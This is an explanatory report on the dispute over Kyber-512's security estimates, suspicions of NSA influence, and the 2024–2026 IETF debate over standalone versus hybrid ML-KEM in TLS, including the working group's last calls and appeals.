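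NIST required every entry to be at least about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which it estimated would take 2¹⁴³ bit operations. Cryptographers call this 143 bits of security, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. Kyber's designers estimated that breaking Kyber-512 would take 2¹⁵¹ operations, give or take 16 bits. In April 2022, MATZOV, a group in the Israeli military, published an improved attack and estimated that it would take 2¹³⁷ operations, six bits below NIST's figure for AES.

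These estimates treat reading from memory as free, which is unrealistic for an attack that needs so much of it. In December 2022 NIST argued that the cost of memory would make up the difference. It cited the teams behind NTRU and NTRU Prime, whose figures suggested to NIST that memory added "something like 20 to 40 bits of security". Adding bits means multiplying costs:

- with 20 bits, 2¹³⁷ × 2²⁰ = 2¹⁵⁷;
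- with 40 bits, 2¹³⁷ × 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁷⁷.

Bernstein worked out these totals from NIST's explanation, which did not state them. He asked whether 177 was right, and NIST replied that its email "speaks for itself".

On the cr.yp.to blog (2023), Bernstein called the calculation "a severe and indefensible miscalculation". A sieving attack repeats the same loop many times, and in each loop the attacker pays for some computation and some memory access. The total cost is therefore

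number of loops × (computation per loop + memory access per loop).

2⁴⁰ is roughly the work of accessing memory in one loop, whereas 2¹³⁷ is the number of bit operations in all the loops. Multiplying the two counts a separate memory access for every bit operation, although one access can fetch data for thousands of them.

In the mailing-list thread *Re: Kyber security level?* (2023), Bernstein applied both methods to the attacks known in 2020, before MATZOV's. A simplified estimate gives 2¹¹⁸ loops. At about 2³⁶ per loop, memory access costs 2¹⁵⁴ in total, and the designers' figure for computation is 2¹⁵¹:

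- adding the costs gives 2¹⁵⁴ + 2¹⁵¹, or slightly more than 2¹⁵⁴;
- multiplying the computation by 2⁴⁰, as he says NIST did, gives 2¹⁹¹.

The second result is more than 100 billion times the first. Bernstein said that 154 left very little margin above 143, that attacks had improved since, and that a proper calculation would be a research project. He did not claim to have proved that Kyber-512 misses the target, but he urged NIST to drop it.

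### The replies

Ray Perlner replied for NIST nine days later that 151 and 154 were not comparable. The designers' 151 includes several factors that the simplified count of 2¹¹⁸ loops leaves out, such as the number of times the attacker has to run the sieve. Many of these factors increase memory access as well as computation, so they should multiply the memory cost too. Bernstein's 154 omits them and is therefore too low. Perlner added that NIST was not claiming that 2¹⁹¹ was accurate, and that NTRU Prime's estimate of memory costs was probably somewhat high. NIST stood by its conclusion that, in realistic models, Kyber-512 was harder to break than AES-128.

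The two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Bernstein had already written that extra loops should multiply the memory cost, and that only computation within a loop should be added to it. They disagreed about where the 33 bits between 118 and 151 came from. If all 33 came from computation within the loops, the total would be Bernstein's 154. If they all came from extra loops, it would be 118 + 33 + 36 = 187. Nobody on the thread fully calculated the split.

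Bernstein found that NIST's method overstated the difficulty of one part of the attack by 12 bits, and he expected the full error to be larger. Subtracting 12 from NIST's range of 157 to 177 leaves 145 to 165, which is still above 143, but by only 2 bits at the lower end.

Chris Peikert, a specialist in lattice cryptography, sided with NIST. He called the accusation "categorically incorrect" and asked Bernstein to withdraw it, though he also said he had not seen detailed calculations of the effect. Perlner then quoted NTRU Prime's own documentation, which says that sieving's huge database "multiplies the real cost" of the attack. Bernstein replied that the quoted formula describes how the work required grows as lattices get larger, and that it contains an unspecified term that could be large in practice, so it does not yield 40 bits for Kyber-512. By then Perlner had ended NIST's part in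 the discussion, saying that nobody except Bernstein seemed to see a significant error. Three days later another participant, Oscar Smith, made the same objection as Bernstein. Smith's example had 2¹¹⁸ loops, each with 2²⁵ operations of computation and 2³⁰ of memory access, so counting memory adds only five bits, not 30.

Mattsson thought the argument had little practical importance because the attacks need impossible amounts of memory. He wanted Kyber-512 for its size. Its public key is 800 bytes, compared with 1,184 for the next larger version, and a typical internet packet carries about 1,300 bytes. Even MATZOV's 2¹³⁷ operations would be 67 million times Bernstein's estimate of the operations performed by all Bitcoin mining in 2022. Bernstein answered that computers get cheaper, attacks on lattices keep improving, and data recorded today may need to stay secret for decades.

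Bernstein also objects that NIST treated NTRU and Kyber inconsistently, a complaint that does not depend on the arithmetic. NIST's 2022 selection report left the smallest version of NTRU, NTRU-509, out of its comparisons because it met the AES-128 target only if memory costs counted. NIST later relied on memory costs to keep Kyber-512. Bernstein argues that without Kyber-512, NTRU would have offered the smallest keys and a wider choice of security levels. NIST said that the report had used the security categories the submitters claimed, but Bernstein points out that both teams had relied on memory costs. NIST could have defended treating the two differently, since NTRU-509 was somewhat weaker by the simplified estimate, at 106 bits against 118 for Kyber-512, but it never explained why it applied different rules.

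Later work has not settled the number. Daniel Apon, one of Bernstein's harshest critics on the thread, wrote in October 2023 that there was "(clearly!) not community consensus" on how to account for an attack's memory use. Other researchers had questioned whether attacks like MATZOV's work as claimed. If they don't, 137 is too low. In the other direction, Bernstein reported in the cr.yp.to blog post *Reducing "gate" counts for Kyber-512* (2023) that he and Tung Chou had cut almost 10 bits from the gate count of a different attack. Their saving relies on the unrealistic assumption that memory use adds nothing to the difficulty of an attack, so it weakens confidence in the old estimates more than it helps a real attacker. In November 2023 another analyst described a way to organise sieving so that it needs less long-distance access to memory. In *Structure of memory access in sieving*, Bernstein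 asked NIST how this affected its assessment.

NIST published the final standard in August 2024 under the name ML-KEM. It kept the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, but recommended the middle one, ML-KEM-768, as the default.

### The denials and the remaining suspicion

Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told Bloomberg in May 2022 that there were "no backdoors" in the coming standards. NIST has consistently said that it alone made the selection, and it rejected Bernstein's charges when New Scientist reported them in October 2023.

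Kyber's design supports the denials. Academics and industry researchers, most of them in Europe, designed it and published their reasons for each choice, which the NSA had refused to do for Simon and Speck. Other cryptographers then spent years attacking Kyber in public. Kyber also has no equivalent of Dual EC's points P and Q. Each user's software generates a fresh table A from a random seed with a public hash function, so there is no fixed table where a designer could have hidden a key. The NSA requires Kyber for classified US government systems, but it specifies the largest version, so the requirement is not an endorsement of Kyber-512.

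Bernstein does not allege a back door of the Dual EC kind. Bernstein (2023) complained that the New Scientist article had misreported him as saying that the NSA was putting secret weaknesses into the standards. He considers a back door in Kyber "much less plausible" than the possibility that the agency is promoting algorithms weak enough for it to break. In 2022 he raised the possibility on the cr.yp.to blog that the NSA was years ahead of the public in finding attacks, noting that the Institute for Defense Analyses, an NSA contractor, had hired several leading codebreaking researchers long before.

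That suspicion is difficult to test. The NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis before academics discovered it, and public research cannot rule out that it has a secret attack on lattices. But public research could not rule out a secret attack on any other design NIST might have chosen, including Bernstein's. Mattsson also asked why the NSA would expose American companies and government bodies to foreign spies. Another participant, Watson Ladd, replied by asking how that logic had worked out for Juniper, the router maker whose Dual EC constant an intruder had replaced.

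## The dispute over standalone ML-KEM at the IETF, 2024 to 2026

While NIST was finishing the ML-KEM standard, engineers at the IETF began working out how TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, should use it. Most wanted a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both. In March 2024 the cryptographer Deirdre Connolly also proposed a standalone option that uses only ML-KEM. Bernstein and other critics say this option weakens security for no good reason and exists because the NSA wants to buy it.

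### Two secrets or one

At the start of a TLS connection, the browser and the server agree on a secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. The main hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, uses both ML-KEM-768 and X25519, an elliptic-curve method that browsers already relied on:

- the browser sends an ML-KEM public key of 1,184 bytes and an X25519 public key of 32 bytes, or 1,216 in all;
- the server encrypts a random value with the ML-KEM key and returns the 1,088-byte result, along with its own 32-byte X25519 public key;
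- each side computes one 32-byte secret from ML-KEM and another from X25519, joins them end to end, and derives the connection's keys from the result.

An attacker who learns only one of the two secrets still cannot compute the keys. The standalone version leaves out X25519, which saves 64 of 2,336 bytes (less than 3%) and a calculation that takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer.

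If someone finds a way to break ML-KEM, an eavesdropper could read every standalone connection recorded since the option came into use. X25519 would still protect hybrid connections until the eavesdropper also had a large quantum computer. Connolly (2026) acknowledges this advantage in the standalone draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, citing formal analyses showing that a hybrid stays secure as long as one of its components does.

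The older half of a hybrid adds protection only if elliptic curves stay hard to break, and that became less certain in December 2026. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate, widespread threat. Latacora, a security consultancy, guesses in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) that the discoveries concern common elliptic curves, including the one behind X25519. If so, hybrids offer less protection than their supporters assumed, though they are still no weaker than ML-KEM alone. The AI company Anthropic had also just published an improved attack on lattices. In *iroh, the NSA and PQC*, dig (2026) says the attack needs a quantum computer and far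 too much computation to be practical against the standardised versions.

### The case for a standalone option

IETF slides presenting the draft described a clean key agreement, without duplicate keys or the logic for combining them. Bernstein replied that almost all the complexity is in ML-KEM and the elliptic-curve code, which servers already have, and that the code joining them adds very little. Other supporters were planning for a time when quantum computers have made elliptic curves useless. One said that adopting hybrids now would force his company into a second large migration later. Bernstein answered that the first quantum attacks will be expensive, so the elliptic-curve layer will still delay attackers and reduce their number.

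Size also matters to Mattsson, who had defended Kyber-512 for its small key. Old equipment can drop a connection when the browser's first message does not fit into one packet, and he said that the hybrid's 1,216 bytes often cause trouble. By his own figures, a hybrid built on ML-KEM-512 would also fit, at 832 bytes, just 32 more than ML-KEM-512 alone. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from choosing the smallest ML-KEM, the version Bernstein trusts least. Mattsson was willing to accept the standalone version because OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, already included it, and a new hybrid would take years to reach users.

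The most practical argument for standalone ML-KEM is that customers want the option. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's rules for classified US systems, specifies ML-KEM-1024. Bernstein quotes an NSA employee who wrote that the agency was looking for products that support it standalone, and that if only one vendor's product complied, that product would go on the approved list. Any company that sells to the government could see the risk of offering only hybrids. The agency's official guidance is less strict. It says that hybrids "may be allowed or required" where protocol standards or the available products make them necessary. Under that wording, the NSA could still have bought TLS products if the IETF had specified only hybrids.

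Other standards bodies also wanted a document they could cite. O-RAN, an industry alliance for mobile networks, and the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi asked the IETF to publish the draft, and the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP asked for stable references. Software already supported standalone ML-KEM, which also had identifying numbers in the public registry of TLS options. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a July 2026 discussion on a cryptography mailing list, Dukhovni (2026) said that the draft merely gave people who chose standalone ML-KEM a stable specification of how to use it.

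### The case against

Bernstein's main objection is that ML-KEM software is new and will contain bugs, even if the mathematics is sound. In a 2026 paper, he used code size to estimate the number of bugs in software for ML-DSA, the signature standard based on Dilithium, and predicted millions of breakable keys a year. He says a similar calculation for ML-KEM would not be hard, but he gives no figure. His general point is easier to accept than his forecast. Programmers have already had to fix Kyber software whose running time leaked secret information, and a second, independent layer limits the damage from such mistakes.

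Supporters answered that the draft would only document an option, not recommend it. Tanja Lange, who co-wrote the history *Dual EC* with Bernstein, objected that readers take any RFC (a document published by the IETF) as an endorsement. Eric Rescorla, the editor of the TLS 1.3 specification, also thought that many people saw RFCs this way and that this was not entirely unreasonable. Bernstein doubted that purchasing managers look up the recommendation in the registry.

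He also accuses supporters of contradicting one another about who would use the option. Some said only the NSA would, so nobody else was at risk, while others praised its speed or pointed out that Google's Chrome had implemented it. Different supporters can have different customers in mind, but the IETF draft does little to clarify who would use it. An earlier version listed regulatory requirements, smaller keys and simplicity as motives. The September 2026 version gives no reason for choosing standalone ML-KEM over a hybrid.

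Nadim Kobeissi, who had built a formal model of TLS, objected that standalone ML-KEM lacks the protection a hybrid keeps when one component fails. He had supported the companion draft for standalone ML-DSA signatures. Signatures carry a different risk, because someone who breaks a signature scheme years from now can forge new signatures but cannot decrypt previously recorded traffic.

### Adoption, appeals and three last calls

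The chairs of the TLS working group, Sean Turner and Joseph Salowey, asked on 1 April 2025 whether the group should adopt the draft, and two weeks later they announced that it would. Bernstein took his objections to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents. The IESG answered his second appeal on 31 October (IESG, 2025). It also asked Paul Wouters, one of the two area directors for security, to review the result of the adoption call. Wouters counted 23 people in favour of adoption, 6 against and 1 ambivalent, and agreed that there was rough consensus. According to Bernstein, Wouters had earlier said that more than 30 participants were in favour. Bernstein called this an overstatement, and Wouters's own count of 23 supports that criticism.

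Before it sends a draft to the IESG, a working group holds a last call, a final round of comments. This draft needed three.

The first working group last call ended in November 2025. Salowey reported that the largest group of participants wanted to publish the draft as it stood, but many wanted changes and a "small, but vocal" number opposed publication. The chairs found no consensus and asked Connolly to add text on the reasons to prefer hybrids.

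The second took place in February 2026 and again failed to produce rough consensus. Bernstein names 22 objectors, including Mattsson, who had supported adoption the year before. Andrew Lee, who campaigned against the draft, put the result at 22 to 21 against publication and said that the chairs never released a count.

The third ran from 24 June to 8 July. On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that more people had supported publication than opposed it, and that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. One earlier critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, said the revised draft had resolved his technical objections, though he took no position on publishing it. Lange wrote that none of her objections had been addressed.

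Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked the chairs for the numbers and their method of weighing the responses. She had objected to the draft in February. Salowey answered that the messages were public, that no fixed threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs did "not intend to release any further detailed analysis". Ivezic, a consultant, thought the decision to publish was defensible but criticised the chairs for giving a fraction without explaining how they had chosen which people to count.

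Under IETF rules, 51% of a working group is not rough consensus and 99% is more than enough, which leaves the chairs wide discretion in between. At ISO, seven-tenths support would have passed the two-thirds threshold that Simon and Speck missed in two of their three ballots, but sustained opposition could still have stopped the project.

Meanwhile, Bernstein renewed his challenge to the adoption decision in January with *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026). The chairs reported in the IETF's *TLS WG Update* (2026) in March that the challenge had failed. In April he appealed to the Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals against the IESG, and the board rejected the appeal on 30 June. Critics then quoted the board's finding that Wouters "did not accurately describe the record". According to a message in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF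 TLS WG*, the board issued a clarification to stop people from reading its response too broadly.

The IESG opened the draft to comments from the whole IETF on 30 July. Its *Last Call* (2026) set a deadline of 13 August and said a decision would follow in the next few weeks. Melnikov, a reviewer for the IETF's security directorate, rated the document "Ready" in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*. As of 1 August, Ivezic knew of no appeal against the July finding. The latest traceable record is a September copy of the draft, still marked as work in progress, so it is unclear whether the IESG has decided or anyone has appealed since.

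### Did the NSA buy the result?

In his June 2026 objection, Bernstein wrote that the NSA "gets to pull the strings here" through its purchasing, without taking official responsibility. He says most supporters of standalone ML-DSA work for companies that sell to the agency. NSA employees also took part directly. Rebecca Guthrie, who works on standards for the agency, supported adoption of the ML-KEM draft, and Connolly thanks her in the draft for a review. Another employee, Mike Jenkins, supported publication in a message that Lee says was Jenkins's first to the list. Bernstein also says one of the two security area directors came from the NSA.

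This is good evidence that the agency influenced the outcome by creating demand, but much weaker evidence that it bought or packed the vote. Two employees could not have turned a minority into a majority of 23 to 6. Most large technology companies sell to the US government, so knowing a supporter's employer is little help in judging whether that person would have opposed the draft without the NSA's business. Some supporters had their own commercial reasons, such as speed or avoiding a second migration. The chairs also ruled against publication twice. Nothing comparable to the NSA's reported payment to RSA has come to light in this dispute.

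The NSA also wants standalone ML-KEM for American secrets, which would be reckless if the agency knew how to break it. This is only partly reassuring, because an NSA programme for protecting classified data, cited by Bernstein, asks for two layers of encryption so that an attacker cannot get in by exploiting just one. Users of that programme would have a second layer even if each layer used standalone ML-KEM, while an ordinary website might not.

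The chairs' method of counting is a more serious problem, because outsiders cannot check it. They published neither names nor weights for the ML-KEM decision, so nobody can tell whether they included Jenkins, or how they treated people who had joined to oppose the draft. Their April 2026 last call on standalone ML-DSA shows how much such choices matter. The chairs described support as almost 4 to 1. Bernstein counted 37 supporters and 14 objectors, and tried to work out where their figure came from:

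- with all 14 objectors, the ratio is 37 ÷ 14 = 2.6;
- without three people who had objected only before the call opened, it is 37 ÷ 11 = 3.4;
- without Bernstein's own objection, which the chairs had kept off the list, it is 37 ÷ 10 = 3.7.

Supporters had a large majority by any of these counts. Bernstein's stronger complaint is that the chairs treated the majority as consensus while important objections remained unanswered. The IESG nevertheless approved the ML-DSA draft on 8 July (IESG, *Document Action*, 2026).

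Bernstein's opponents say that his own behaviour has damaged the discussion. The chairs placed him under moderation, so they had to approve his messages before the list received them. The IESG upheld an earlier period of moderation, but the chairs apologised for leaving it in place too long and wrongly holding back a message. They moderated him again during the third last call, with delays of up to two business days, though his long objection of 27 June did reach the list. Lee says the stated reason was a copyright notice on Bernstein's messages that forbade modified versions. Bernstein says he uses the notice because the IESG had posted an altered version of one of his appeals.

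A participant replying to Lee in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* said that the IETF does not vote, and that chairs may ignore dozens of newcomers who turn up to oppose a draft. He had known Jenkins for years from IETF meetings, and thought Jenkins's first message showed only that Bernstein and his "acolytes have poisoned the debate". By the same rule, chairs could ignore an NSA employee who had never posted before, although Jenkins's attendance at meetings might make him an established participant.

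### A warning about random numbers

Dual EC entered the draft through a separate argument. Jacob Appelbaum, a security researcher who had reported on the Snowden documents, noticed that ML-KEM can reveal raw output from a random-number generator. When the server encrypts its random value for the client, the client recovers that value exactly. If the server uses a generator like Dual EC, a malicious client might be able to exploit that output.

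Kyber's designers hashed the random value before using it, to hide the random number generator's output. NIST removed this step from ML-KEM because the standard requires an approved generator. It is normally reasonable to assume that an approved generator is secure, but NIST had once approved Dual EC.

The version of 20 July added a warning that this value is another place where TLS may disclose random output, and cites experiments by Checkoway and colleagues. Another message in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* objected that the leak is not specific to standalone ML-KEM, since TLS servers already send other random values unencrypted. That is correct. A hybrid would not solve the problem, because it contains the same ML-KEM exchange and a server normally draws its X25519 secret from the same generator.

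### What the IETF recommends

The IESG approved the specification for the hybrids on 18 June 2026, according to the IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (2026), and it is now RFC 10024, on the standards track. It defines three combinations of ECDHE and ML-KEM, and the registry marks one of them, X25519MLKEM768, as recommended.

Connolly's draft is to become an informational RFC, and the registry marks all three sizes of standalone ML-KEM "N" for not recommended. The July version added the official definition of "N", which is that the IETF has made no statement on whether the method is suitable. The mark does not imply that the method is flawed. Another part of the IETF was stricter. Ivezic notes that the specification for OpenPGP, which encrypts email and files, allows lattice-based encryption only in hybrids.

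### How governments hedge

France and Germany have advised using hybrids, and their stated reasons are technical and don't include distrust of the NSA. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, argued in 2022 that researchers had not studied the new algorithms long enough to rely on them alone, though it made an exception for signatures built only from hash functions. Its German counterpart, the BSI, gave similar reasons and was also concerned about software that leaks secrets. The BSI also recommends two alternatives to ML-KEM that are more conservative, one of them Bernstein's Classic McEliece.

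US policy on hybrids in TLS is less definite. NIST (2026) announced in November that it would add post-quantum algorithms to its guidelines for TLS, but its list of planned changes does not mention hybrids.

South Korea and China have gone further and set out to choose their own algorithms. A South Korean competition selected two encryption methods and two signature schemes in January 2025, and a Chinese institute called for proposals the following month. Both countries already had national ciphers before the Snowden leaks, so these programmes are weak evidence of a reaction to Dual EC. South Korea's two encryption methods reduce its dependence on NIST's choices, but they are based on lattices, like ML-KEM, so they would not necessarily protect it from a general advance in attacks on lattices.
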